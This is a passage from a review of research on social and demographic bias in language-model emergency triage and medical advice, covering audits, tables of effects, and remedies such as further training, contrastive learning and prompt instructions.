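| Need for an interpreter | An examination in person, because the history may be incomplete | Treating a short history as a sign of mild illness |

When a social detail justifies changing a model's advice, the change is usually toward more care. An auditor should therefore be most suspicious when a social detail lowers the urgency rating, although raising it can also be wrong.

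### Frequent visits and psychiatric emergencies

Most audits can't show whether a changed answer was a worse one. Jarrett and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) addressed this by checking models' answers against what later happened to real patients. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the design. The researchers drew emergency records from two US academic hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Stanford Medicine in California. They paired patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open models which of the two was at higher risk and should go first. When given only neutral clinical facts, all three models picked the right patient at rates well above chance.

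The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who had deteriorated. They counted it as harm when the model switched its choice from that patient to the other. This definition doesn't rely on a nurse's triage level or a doctor's decision to admit, either of which may be biased.

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) gives the main results from 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of patient detail. Describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department caused harmful shifts in urgency with every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

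Those percentages are the worst cases, but they are large for this task. If a model picked the right patient in 70 of 100 pairs, nine harmful switches and no helpful ones would lower that to 61, compared with 50 for guessing. Random variation would also cause some switches, but it should affect the versions that mention race just as much. Those versions showed no consistent shift, which suggests that random variation isn't the main explanation.

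The definition of harm has a weakness. The researchers added the labels themselves, so the outcomes can't show whether real frequent visitors deteriorate more or less often than other patients with the same symptoms. If they deteriorated less often, a well-calibrated model would lower their priority and still be wrong about every one who got worse. The study is good evidence that a label can outweigh correct evidence elsewhere in the record, but it can't establish how much weight a model should give the label. A hospital could estimate that by comparing its own patients who had many earlier visits with those who had few, although some patients may have deteriorated because staff made them wait.

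Alexander also reports that stigmatising phrasing did more harm than neutral phrasing of the same idea in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But UT Southwestern's examples don't really express the same idea. One pair sets "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" against "17 visits in the past 12 months", so only the neutral version mentions illness. Another compares a patient on maintenance therapy for opioid addiction with one who injected heroin that day. Injecting heroin raises the risk of overdose and infection, which should make the case more urgent if anything. Some of the measured effect of wording may therefore come from differences in the facts described.

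### Housing, drugs and danger at home

Aljohani and colleagues tested a wider range of details in children's emergency care. They took 352 real visits, added one line about the child's background, and compared the ESI level each model assigned with the one it gave the unchanged case. In the prompt, they listed these details as invalid reasons for a rating and told the models to judge only the clinical facts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a general open model from 2024, before any further training on triage. The model gave identical answers across five runs of the same cases, so random variation doesn't explain the changes.

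| Line added to the case | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| No recent emergency visits | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| Several visits for similar complaints | 19.3% | 6.0% |
| No psychiatric history | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and past hospital stay | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| No history of substance use | 10.8% | 2.3% |
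| Active substance-use disorder | 19.9% | 6.5% |
| Safe home | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| Concerns about safety at home | 1.7% | 33.0% |

Reassuring details changed many ratings too. The alarming version changed about twice as many ratings as the reassuring one for substance use and safety at home, but a similar number for housing, earlier visits and psychiatric history. Adding that a child had a stable home made the rating less urgent in 18% of cases, although most readers would have assumed this without being told. Comparing opposite versions of a detail is therefore more informative than comparing either version with a case that omits it.

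Homelessness led to more urgent ratings for children, as it did for adults in the audit by Omar, Soffer and colleagues. Homeless children may need somewhere safe to go afterwards, but the ESI level mainly determines who gets seen first, so the higher urgency looks like over-triage unless the illness itself is more dangerous for them.

Concern about safety at home had the largest effect in the table. To check that the models still responded to relevant facts, Aljohani and colleagues also added clinical findings. A line saying that the child would probably need blood tests, scans, fluids and medicines made Qwen2.5-7B's rating more urgent in 36% of cases, hardly more often than the concern about safety did. Yet the need for several resources is what separates level 3 from level 4, while the prompt had ruled out domestic safety as a factor. Giving a more urgent rating because of the safety concern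 is still arguably the better answer, since an injured child may be hiding the cause and may be sitting in the waiting room beside the person responsible. Aljohani and colleagues accept that this detail can sometimes be clinically meaningful.

The effect of mentioning substance use looks most like dismissal of the patient, because it made the rating less urgent about three times as often as more urgent. Overdose and withdrawal are reasons to treat someone sooner, and it is hard to think of a medical reason why substance use would make a case less urgent. However, the direction of the effect depends on the model. After Aljohani and colleagues trained the same model further on nurses' ratings, it raised the urgency for these patients in 5.1% of cases and lowered it in 2.6%.

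The results for psychiatric history and frequent visits don't match those of Jarrett and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B rated children's cases as more urgent when they included a psychiatric history, and several earlier visits made little difference compared with none. The different tasks may explain part of the mismatch. Nurses who use the ESI treat a suicidal patient as high risk, so a psychiatric history may push a model towards level 2. A model that has to predict who will deteriorate may instead treat the same history as a sign that the symptoms aren't physical. The patients' ages and the models also differed, so these two studies can't show which difference matters.

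In the same audit, the further-trained model gave a less urgent level in 10.5% of cases when the text included a line about the child arriving during a busy night or weekend. A crowded hospital may make patients wait longer, but it doesn't make their illness less urgent.

### Age among children

There is a better medical reason for age to change an urgency rating than for most of these details. A fever in a newborn can mean a dangerous infection, and a baby can't describe pain. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* tested a language model on pairs of children from emergency records. When the pair was an infant and an adolescent, the model correctly identified the more urgent case nearly 90% of the time if it was the infant, but only half the time if it was the adolescent.

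Favouring infants is reasonable when there is little evidence about which child is sicker, but not when the older child is clearly sicker. In these pairs, the model did no better than chance at recognising that the older child was sicker. However, each pair compared two different real children, so the adolescents' notes may have been harder to interpret.

### A single sentence of doubt

The words staff use to describe a patient can also change a model's answer. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) invented notes about patients with four conditions: sickle cell disease (an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain), obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia (widespread pain that no blood test or scan can confirm). They replaced neutral wording with up to 21 stigmatising phrases without changing the vital signs or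 test results.

The phrases were of three kinds: doubt, blame and maligning. Phrases of doubt call the patient's own report into question, such as saying he "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10, when the neutral note gives the same score as a fact. In an example of blame, a patient who has trouble getting to the pharmacy is called "noncompliant". Maligning phrases are demeaning labels, such as "narcotic dependent" for someone who needs opioids during pain attacks.

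Nine models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen-3.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.0) each chose a treatment from four options. The least intensive option scored 0, the two middle options scored 50 and the most comprehensive scored 100. For sickle cell pain, the options ranged from an anti-inflammatory injection to a large dose of a strong opioid.

All nine models recommended less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. One such sentence changed the answers significantly, and the effect grew with four sentences and again with seven. The researchers also varied the patients' names, ages, genders and races across 128 versions of each case, but these details affected the answers far less than the stigmatising language did.

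Some of the phrases change the facts as well as the tone. A patient who "frequently overuses oxycodone" has a bigger problem than one who "sometimes requires more" than prescribed, and a careful doctor might treat the two differently. Phrases that express doubt about the patient hardly change the facts. The word "insisting", for example, adds nothing about how bad the pain is. Yet doubt reduced treatment more than blame or maligning did, so changed facts can't explain the whole effect.

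A better objection is that the scoring treats more care as better care. In the obesity case, a model gets full marks for ordering a scan and referring the patient to a surgeon, but some people with sore knees need neither. The study also measured treatment, not triage. But severe pain can put a patient at ESI level 2, so a model that gives less weight to reported pain would probably assign a less urgent level too. The same models also filled in a questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes, which includes a question about whether a patient is likely to exaggerate discomfort. Stigmatising notes worsened the questionnaire scores for every model and every condition.

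The effect on treatment was largest for fibromyalgia, where no test result could dispel the doubt. Demographic labels also seem to have the most influence where the clinical facts give the least guidance. Clinicians often express doubt in their notes, so this wording could also carry racial bias indirectly. If staff express doubt about one group's pain more than another's, a model that reads their notes will recommend less treatment for that group, even if the notes never mention race.

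### The referring doctor's opinion

Specialists often use another doctor's letter to decide which patients to see first. In *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this task in rheumatology, which covers diseases of the joints and immune system. Physicians wrote 30 cases, and the researchers rephrased each one three times. They then made 57 different changes to the patient's background, the clinical context or the wording, and sent more than 200,000 queries to five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

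Race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status and a language barrier had no detectable effect, although the researchers had expected social and demographic details to distort the answers most. Describing the patient as anxious raised the share of answers that attributed the problem to psychological causes from 4.5% to 13.1%. When the referring clinician's note was dismissive, the models' urgency ratings matched the experts' less often, mainly because the models rated cases as less urgent.

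A human specialist would reasonably take a colleague's opinion into account, because a doctor who has examined the patient may have noticed something that the letter leaves out. In this experiment, though, physicians had confirmed the right answer for each case and the clinical facts stayed the same, so following the dismissive remark made the models less accurate. An anxious manner deserves even less weight, since most people with swollen, painful joints would be worried, and worry doesn't make arthritis less likely.

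Remarks from people other than doctors can also lower the urgency a model assigns. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, when family or friends played down the symptoms in borderline cases, most of the resulting shifts were towards less urgent care.

### Typing errors, dialect and language

When people write to a chatbot themselves, the way they write can make the model treat their case as less urgent. Gourabathina and colleagues tested this in *The Medium is the Message* (2025) with four models, including GPT-4. They added typing errors, extra spaces and uncertain or dramatic wording to patients' messages, and swapped or removed signs of gender, while keeping the clinical content. The changes raised the share of answers that told patients to manage at home by about 7 to 9%. The models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

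A typing error has no medical meaning. If anything, it may suggest that the writer is in pain, elderly or using a second language. But someone who isn't sure whether the pain spreads to the arm has given less information, which is a reason to ask another question rather than reassure them. A later study by the same group suggests that physicians cope with such changes better than models do.

Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, argues that triage systems can find a person at risk of a heart attack but fail the woman who only says she feels "just off". This is a columnist's argument, not a measurement, but there is a gap in the audits here, because most of them start from cases that a professional has already put into clear clinical language.

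African American dialect changed OLMo 2's answers in the test by Tonneau and colleagues, although dialect should not affect urgency. The cause could be a learned prejudice or a misunderstanding of the words. Either could lead someone with an emergency to stay at home, but they need different remedies. *AI Triage in Primary Care* warns that language software is extremely sensitive to dialect, mixed languages and limited English, and that evaluations rarely account for them.

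Researchers have more often tested statements about the patient's language. Jarrett and colleagues found no consistent harm from them, and the rheumatology study found no detectable effect. In Aljohani and colleagues' audit, Qwen2.5-7B gave a more urgent rating in 17.1% of cases when an added line said that a child's family needed an interpreter, compared with 4.8% when the line said that the family spoke English.

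Some extra caution is defensible, because the nurse may be missing part of the history. Human staff may also make the opposite mistake and assign too little urgency. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* found under-triage in 10.4% of mental and behavioural health visits by patients who preferred Spanish, and in 8.3% of those by patients who preferred English. The rates for Black, Hispanic and white patients were within half a percentage point of each other.

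None of these results covers a person who types their symptoms in Spanish. Mentioning an interpreter in a fluent English record leaves the clinical facts as they were, whereas writing in Spanish changes every word. A model that learned less medicine from Spanish text could therefore miss an emergency. What a model has learned can depend on the language. For example, the original Mistral 7B ranked racial groups differently for the same diseases in French and in English. To measure the effect on triage, bilingual clinicians would need to translate a set of cases, check that the translations describe the same illness, and compare the advice in each language with the same expert verdict.

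## Can better data or further training correct the model?

Further training can make a model's urgency ratings much less sensitive to details about the patient, and in one case it also brought them closer to nurses' ratings. The evidence for changing the original training text is much weaker, because few researchers have retrained a model on corrected text and then measured its advice. Most of the remedies researchers have tested are designed to produce invariance, the same answer for every group. Researchers have given much less attention to demographic calibration, which would keep the differences between groups that real risk supports.

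### Documenting the data

Developers can't correct a gap in a dataset if they don't know it exists. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, which aim to make such gaps visible. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients, clinicians, data scientists and regulators. They settled on the final list after three rounds of online voting and a two-day meeting.

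Eighteen of the recommendations are for people who build datasets and cover what to document, including where the data came from and its limitations. The other 11 are for people who use a dataset to develop or test a health tool, and cover checking for biases that could affect particular groups. Following the recommendations is voluntary unless a funder or regulator requires it. Alderman and colleagues describe how people agreed on the recommendations but don't report whether tools become fairer when developers follow them.

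A dataset with no errors can still reflect inequality, as accurate records of healthcare costs did in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. Developers can learn about that kind of label bias from a dataset's documentation, but they still need a better measure of illness.

The recommendations suit hospital records better than the text used for pretraining. A hospital can count its patients by age and sex, but most web pages about a disease don't describe any particular patient. HC4, the medical corpus of 89 billion tokens, is a good example of the documentation that is practical for pretraining text. Maslenkova and colleagues list its 15 sources, the size of each and the rules for excluding documents. Readers can learn from these details that HC4 contains only English documents whose licences allow commercial use, but not which patients the articles are about.

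A carefully chosen corpus may still produce a biased model. Maslenkova and colleagues had their nine small models complete sentences about people of different ethnic groups, then used software to measure the tone. The models trained on HC4 generally wrote more neutral text than the Wikipedia passages the sentences came from. Yet in the opioid test, one of those models assigned a higher probability to all nine drugs when the patient was American Indian or Alaska Native, a bias that a check of tone alone would have missed.

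### Rebalancing the text and adding missing groups

A developer can rebalance a corpus by repeating passages about some groups or dropping passages about others, but choosing a target is difficult. In The Pile, Hispanic people account for about 9% of the mentions of racial groups near mentions of diabetes, compared with 19% of the US population and an estimated 25% of diabetes cases, so matching either share would mean adding text. Indigenous people have the highest rate of diabetes, but they account for about 5% of the mentions and only 2% of the cases, so matching their share of cases would mean removing more than half of the passages about them.

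Giving every group an equal share of the training data would provide more data about small groups but misrepresent who has diabetes. The right balance depends on whether the developer wants the model to reflect who usually has diabetes or to learn enough about each group to advise its members well. This is a good reason to accept Hansen and colleagues' view that no ideal distribution exists.

Rebalancing also changes only how often a group appears, not how the text describes it. Repeating a passage in which a doctor dismisses a woman's chest pain would make the problem worse. Changing the number of mentions may also have little effect on the model, since those counts poorly predicted how models ranked racial groups.

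Adding new text is more promising where a group is nearly absent. *Large language models and synthetic health data* suggests that models could write artificial records to better represent small groups, but warns that these may repeat existing biases. It cites a study in which artificial sleep data was more realistic for some age groups than for others. More fundamentally, asking GPT-4 for a thousand records of Indigenous patients with a perforated ulcer would produce more text, but no new facts about those patients. GPT-4 would also add its own biases to artificial records, such as making nearly every patient with sarcoidosis Black.

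Real records and articles, including those in other languages, are harder to collect, but they can add knowledge. Han, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice* that uneven amounts of text across languages cause significant differences in performance. More Spanish medical text would probably help someone who describes chest pain in Spanish more than any change to the English text would.

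### Deleting demographic terms and false claims

A model needs words for sex, age and race to learn real differences in risk, such as those for ectopic pregnancy and heart attacks. If developers deleted these words from the training data, the model would have to give everyone the average risk. People would still write "I'm a 50-year-old woman" in their messages, and the model would have learned little about what that means for their health.

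Deleting mentions of the patient's group might not even hide it. Ahsan and colleagues cite work showing that language models can often infer a patient's race from clinical notes that no longer mention it explicitly.

Removing false claims is a narrower remedy that could improve calibration because it targets accuracy. However, a search for "thicker skin" also finds articles that call the claim a myth, and deleting those too would remove the text from which the model could learn to reject the claim when a user repeats it. Outdated advice is harder to remove. The 2009 kidney equation, for example, was standard for years and appears in thousands of otherwise sound articles. Keeping these texts and adding clear corrections would probably be better, though a direct test would require training the same model with and without them.

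### Filtering out stigmatising notes

Developers who train models on hospital notes could first remove the ones that disparage patients. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, trained Llama-3 8B to find stigmatising language about addiction. On a test set where half the notes contained such language, the model scored 0.97 and a keyword search scored 0.68, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed notes and false alarms.

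The score fell to 0.76 on 288,130 notes from another hospital system, where only 0.72% were stigmatising. In 10,000 such notes, about 72 would be stigmatising. The published scores imply that the model, used as a filter, would catch about 70 of them but also flag roughly 125 neutral notes, so most of the notes it removed would be harmless. Some of these false alarms may be correct, since an expert who reviewed 93 false alarms from the first hospital found that 10 of the notes were stigmatising.

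Models without this training are much worse filters. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026), the most accurate version of Llama 3.1 8B flagged 94% of stigmatising notes but also 53% of neutral ones. Mistakes were most common in long notes about complicated illness. A developer who used this filter would discard the notes of many of the sickest patients.

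Even a perfect filter could do harm by deleting useful medical information along with stigmatising language. "Alcoholic cirrhosis" was among the most common stigmatising terms in Sethi and colleagues' data, appearing in about 4,800 notes. Deleting those notes would remove much of what a model could learn about liver disease in people who drink heavily. Rewriting "insists that the pain is a 10" as "reports that the pain is a 10" would keep the medical facts, but the notes would still reflect any failure to order tests because staff doubted the patient. Neither study trained a model on filtered notes, so the effect on advice is unknown.

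### Training on pairs of answers

Further training is easier to test because it starts from a finished model. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. A second model, called the teacher, helps to decide which is better. The method has five steps:

1. Take a medical question that doesn't describe the patient's group.
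2. Have the teacher answer it. This is the reference answer.
3. Have the teacher rewrite the question to include a randomly chosen sex, race or ethnicity.
4. Have the model under training answer the rewritten question twice.
5. Compare both answers with the reference. The one closer in meaning wins.

The training then minimises this penalty for each pair:

penalty = −log σ(β(W − L) − γ)

W and L are the average log-probabilities per token that the model gives to the winning and losing answers. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, β scales the difference between W and L, and γ is the margin that the scaled difference should reach. If β is 2, γ is 0.5, W is −0.5 and L is −0.6, the penalty is 0.85. If training then moves W to −0.4 and L to −0.9, the penalty falls to 0.47.

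Poulain and colleagues trained four models, using Google's Gemini as the teacher and about 1,500 questions from the collection that accompanies Google's health equity toolbox. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, and two medical models, Meditron 7B and Llama 3-OpenBioLLM 8B. Before the training, changing the patient's demographic group moved OpenBioLLM's probability of recommending a scan or referral by more than 15 percentage points in 6 of 10 questions, and by as much as 35 points. Afterwards, the largest gaps between groups shrank for all four models, in both pain treatment and referrals. The researchers give few exact figures for the improvement.

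They also report success on a "triage" task, but in it models rated their agreement with statements such as "this patient is exaggerating their level of pain" rather than how urgently patients needed care.

This training aims to make the advice the same for every group, so the reference answer determines what every group gets. If the teacher defaults to a white man when the patient is undescribed, the training will push everyone else's advice towards advice for a white man. For a question about abdominal pain, it could reward an answer that leaves out the possibility of pregnancy. Poulain and colleagues recognise this problem and say that developers must first check each question for justified differences between groups. The winning answer may also be unfair, since it only has to be closer to the reference than the losing one. Even an answer very similar in meaning to the reference overall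 can differ from it on whether to go to hospital.

Accuracy did not fall much on 500 questions about medical research abstracts. This suggests that the model kept most of its general knowledge, but such questions don't test whether it still makes correct distinctions between patients.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning works on a model's internal representation of a question instead of its answers. It moves the representations of some texts closer together and others further apart. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*, used it in a method called EquityGuard. Each training example has three versions of one question. The anchor describes a patient with diabetes, the positive describes an African-American patient with diabetes, and the negative describes an African-American patient with diabetes and a low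 income. If d is the distance between two representations, the extra penalty is:

max(0, m + d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative))

This penalty reaches zero only when the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is, by at least a margin, m. The researchers set m to 1 and added a tenth of this penalty to the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. The added penalty therefore brings the patient with a stated race closer to the undescribed patient, as intended, but pushes the low-income patient away, although all three have the same illness. That seems to work against the stated aim of making such details irrelevant.

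The results are mixed, which fits this objection. Ji and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral v0.3 on matching patients to clinical trials, where a higher score means suitable trials appear nearer the top of the list. For Llama, the range of scores across racial groups narrowed from 4.9 points to 0.7, partly because the score for Asian patients fell from 72.6% to 70.5%. Scores for other groups changed much more.

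| Patient described as | Llama 3 8B, before → after | Mistral v0.3, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LGBT+ | 57.4% → 65.6% | 66.9% → 63.3% |
| Low-income | 81.3% → 89.8% | 73.4% → 56.7% |
| Unemployed | 83.4% → 87.4% | 70.7% → 75.5% |
| Disabled | 79.1% → 59.9% | 50.4% → 56.9% |
| Illiterate | 58.5% → 64.0% | 57.9% → 61.0% |
| Homeless | 66.8% → 71.3% | 65.4% → 68.8% |

Llama became much worse at finding trials for disabled patients, and Mistral for low-income ones. Llama's gap between the best-served and worst-served groups in the table grew from 26 to 30 points. Yet Ji and colleagues' two summary measures of unfairness fell by 28% and 32% for Llama, so an average improvement can hide serious harm to one group.

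EquityGuard did better on medical exam questions. Llama's error rate fell from 22.0% to 20.3% for Black patients and from 18.4% to 12.7% for low-income patients. But it also fell from 20.6% to 19.3% when the question didn't mention a group, so some of the gain was a general improvement. The researchers had removed questions focused on sex or race. The test therefore couldn't show whether the model had stopped making legitimate distinctions between groups, and it didn't cover triage.

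### Ten models and children's triage

The audit by Aljohani and colleagues is the most relevant test of further training because it measured Emergency Severity Index (ESI) levels. They checked whether adding one line about the child or the visit to 352 emergency cases changed the ESI level a model assigned.

The researchers had already trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, on nurses' ratings, using a method that leaves the model's original numbers unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If a layer contains a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, a full correction needs 16 million new ones. Writing the correction as the product of two smaller tables, 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000, reduces that to 128,000. A hospital can therefore afford to do the training itself and keep its records private.

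Across all the added lines, the training cut the share of changed ratings from 16.0% to 5.3%. The table shows nine of the audit's ten original models. The researchers dropped the tenth, MedGemma-4B-PT, because it gave the same answer in all five runs for only 3.7% of cases. The table's last column comes from a companion study by Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, which compared the models' ratings with nurses' ratings without any added lines.

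| Model | Changed by race or language | Changed by income, insurance or housing | Disagreed with nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, further trained | 4.6% | 5.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 16.8% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 22.8% | 25.8% | 45.6% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | 12.6% | 20.3% | 67.6% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 40.5% | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 71.7% | 70.7% | 50.0% |
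| MedLLaMA2-7B | 10.5% | 6.7% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.7% | 58.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.8% | 56.8% | 52.6% |

Larger models weren't reliably steadier. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen changed its ratings more often than the 7-billion one, and both large MedGemma models did far worse than the small one. Medical training didn't reliably help either. Random variation explains little of this, because these nine models gave identical or nearly identical answers when the researchers repeated the same cases.

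A model can be steady without being accurate. MedLLaMA2-7B was the second steadiest model, yet its ratings differed from the nurses' in 83% of cases, nearly always because it rated the child as more urgent. If a model puts almost everyone at level 2, its answers will rarely change, but it will be useless for deciding who goes first. The further-trained Qwen is more impressive because it became both steadier and more accurate. Measured against the nurses' levels, its under-triage fell from 20.7% to 13.4% and its over-triage from 31.0% to 12.5%.

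### What the training removed

Adding "White" to a case changed 15.9% of the original Qwen's ratings, and adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed 19.0%, so much of the instability came from adding any line at all. A better measure of bias than the share of changed ratings is the difference between opposite lines. Each line's score is the share of ratings that became less urgent minus the share that became more urgent.

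| Lines compared | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| White or Black | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |
| English-speaking or needs an interpreter | 17.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Private insurance or none | 7.7 points | 4.5 points |
| Stable or unstable housing | 30.7 points | 3.7 points |
| Safe home or safety concerns | 45.7 points | 5.7 points |

The gap between Black and white children was tiny both before and after the training, since 1.1 points is about four cases. The other gaps shrank, and the reduction for housing was large. In these four comparisons, both versions of the model more often gave the less urgent rating to the child with the more fortunate background.

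The training also reduced the share of cases in which concerns about safety at home made the rating more urgent, from 33.0% to 3.7%. This is a success by the audit's own standard, but it is probably worse for children who are in danger.

After the training, the model still responded to symptoms that the researchers added. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, it gave a more urgent level in every case, compared with 86% before the training. For severe pain, the share rose from 64% to 90%. These are dramatic symptoms, however, and the audit didn't test whether the model still responded to weaker but legitimate reasons to treat one child sooner than another.

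A model that learns to copy nurses' triage decisions will also learn some of their biases and mistakes. In the companion study, physicians agreed with the nurse's level in 74 of the first 100 cases they reviewed, nearly the same rate at which the trained model agreed with nurses overall. Over-triage at level 3 often exceeds 25% at that hospital.

An audit that adds a line of demographic information to a case could easily miss bias learned from the training records. Those records contained the child's age, symptoms, vital signs and medical history, but the listed fields didn't include race, language or insurance. Suppose nurses underestimated how urgently some Black children with asthma needed care. Without race in the records, the model would learn to underestimate the urgency of asthma in general. Adding "Black" or "White" to a new case would then change nothing, and the audit would find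 no bias.

### Editing a model's internal representations

A developer could change a model's activations while it runs instead of retraining it. This is possible in principle because Ahsan and colleagues found where OLMo-7B-Instruct represents a patient's sex. When they edited these activations, the quality of the writing hardly changed, as measured by how predictable the text was to another model.

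They used the method to study bias, not to correct triage, and it has problems as a remedy. Replacing "female" with "male" before a model judges chest pain would give everyone the answer for men, including women for whom pregnancy is medically relevant. The edit also needed different strengths, twice the normal activations for invented patients and five times for sentences about nurses and secretaries. Because the same edit worked on both, a correction for medical advice could also alter unrelated text.

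The evidence is discouraging for race, which was harder to locate. In the experiment on Gemma-2, switching off every signal related to race changed the model's preferences on realistic medical questions by less than 3%. Editing may become useful for finding bias that doesn't appear in a model's explanations, but it is still far from being able to correct that bias.

### Do the gains survive new tasks?

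Poulain and colleagues provide the best evidence that better data or further training can correct a model. They trained models on one set of questions, and the models then improved on separate tests about pain and referrals. The improvement was nearly as large when each model acted as its own teacher, which suggests that much of the improvement came from making each model more consistent with itself.

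The evidence for the trained Qwen is weaker. Aljohani and colleagues repeated their audit on 245 cases based on the ESI handbook, and over 96% of the ratings stayed the same. They describe these cases as external, but the model had trained on 245 handbook cases matching the same description. If they are the same cases, the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle new ones.

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. When the researchers gave the trained model passages from the ESI handbook, its disagreement with nurses rose from 26% to 66%, mostly through over-triage. Removing the vital signs raised it only to 30%. The researchers didn't repeat the bias audit under either condition. A hospital would therefore need to test the model again after changing its instructions or training it further.

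### Training on better labels

None of these training methods directly targets demographic calibration. That would require labels that measure illness equally well in every group, such as the signs of uncontrolled disease that Obermeyer and colleagues looked at instead of cost. A model trained on such labels could keep the real differences in risk without the ones that came from nurses' decisions. Multicalibration could then reduce the remaining errors within smaller groups.

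Aljohani and colleagues are building a benchmark that checks triage levels against patients' outcomes and resource use. This is a better standard than nurses' ratings alone, but the choice of outcome still matters. If staff order fewer blood tests and scans for some children than for equally ill others, those children will look less urgent when resources are counted. Staff are less likely to overlook later deterioration, but it is rarer, so a hospital would need many more records to learn from it.

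## What can be corrected in a system already in use?

A hospital that buys access to a commercial model usually can't retrain it, nor can a small company that builds a health chatbot on another firm's model. They can still change the model's instructions, the patient details it receives, and what happens to an answer before anyone acts on it. Most of these changes are easy to try, but some have made a model less fair, and the same change can improve one model and worsen another.

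### Telling the model to ignore demographics

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews told five models to use only signs of clinical severity and not to let demographics influence them. In a separate test, they asked for step-by-step reasoning about the main complaint, the vital signs and the resources needed, and then an ESI level. The table shows how often swapping the patient's sex changed the level. The figure in brackets is the net direction, calculated as before. It is positive if the woman more often got the less urgent level.

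| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore demographics | Told to reason in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% (+4.4%) | 11.3% (+4.1%) | 57.5% (+8.6%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% (+1.7%) | 11.7% (+0.6%) | 11.6% (0.0%) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% (+0.5%) | 38.1% (−4.2%) | 46.9% (−3.5%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% (−0.5%) | 34.3% (+0.8%) | 46.9% (+0.9%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% (−1.8%) | 48.9% (−1.0%) | 63.9% (−3.4%) |

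The instruction to ignore demographics removed about two-thirds of Gemini's bias without reducing its agreement with nurses, but made almost no difference to DeepSeek. GPT-4.1-Nano had been close to balanced, but after the instruction it put men at a disadvantage about as often as DeepSeek put women at a disadvantage. Young and Matthews suggest that such instructions can draw a model's attention to the details it should ignore. Random variation would not favour one sex, though it may account for some of the extra changes, since Young and Matthews measured it only for Gemini.

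Aljohani and colleagues gave the models in their paediatric audit a similar instruction, yet GPT-OSS-120B still changed 41% of its ratings when the researchers added a line about the child or the visit. They didn't run the audit without the instruction, so the instruction may have helped a little.

An instruction to pay attention to demographics can also lead a model to mention demographic details missing from the question. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, gave 47 models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, with and without a sentence asking for attention to equity. Such details appeared in 0.7% of answers without the sentence and 33.1% with it. Most were harmless general statements, such as how common a disease is in some group. But in 2.4% of answers they changed the model's choice, nearly always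 to a wrong one.

In one case, a 40-year-old woman had a painless swelling in her neck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis, a temporary inflammation of the thyroid gland. With the equity sentence, it referred to disease rates in "Black and Hispanic women", although the question didn't include her race, and wrongly chose a different thyroid disease. Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%, so a hospital that checked only overall accuracy would probably not notice the problem.

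### Asking for more reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning made all five models in *EQUITRIAGE* agree less with nurses. Gemini's bias seems to disappear only because the model put 93% of patients at level 1, the most urgent. DeepSeek's net bias against women roughly doubled. Young and Matthews think that when a model has to list risk factors, it treats each one as a reason for more urgency.

Other researchers found the opposite. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), an earlier version of the triage study by Lee and colleagues, reports significantly less bias, and sometimes none, with step-by-step prompts and reasoning models. The study by Lee and colleagues was much smaller than the other and used different models and prompts.

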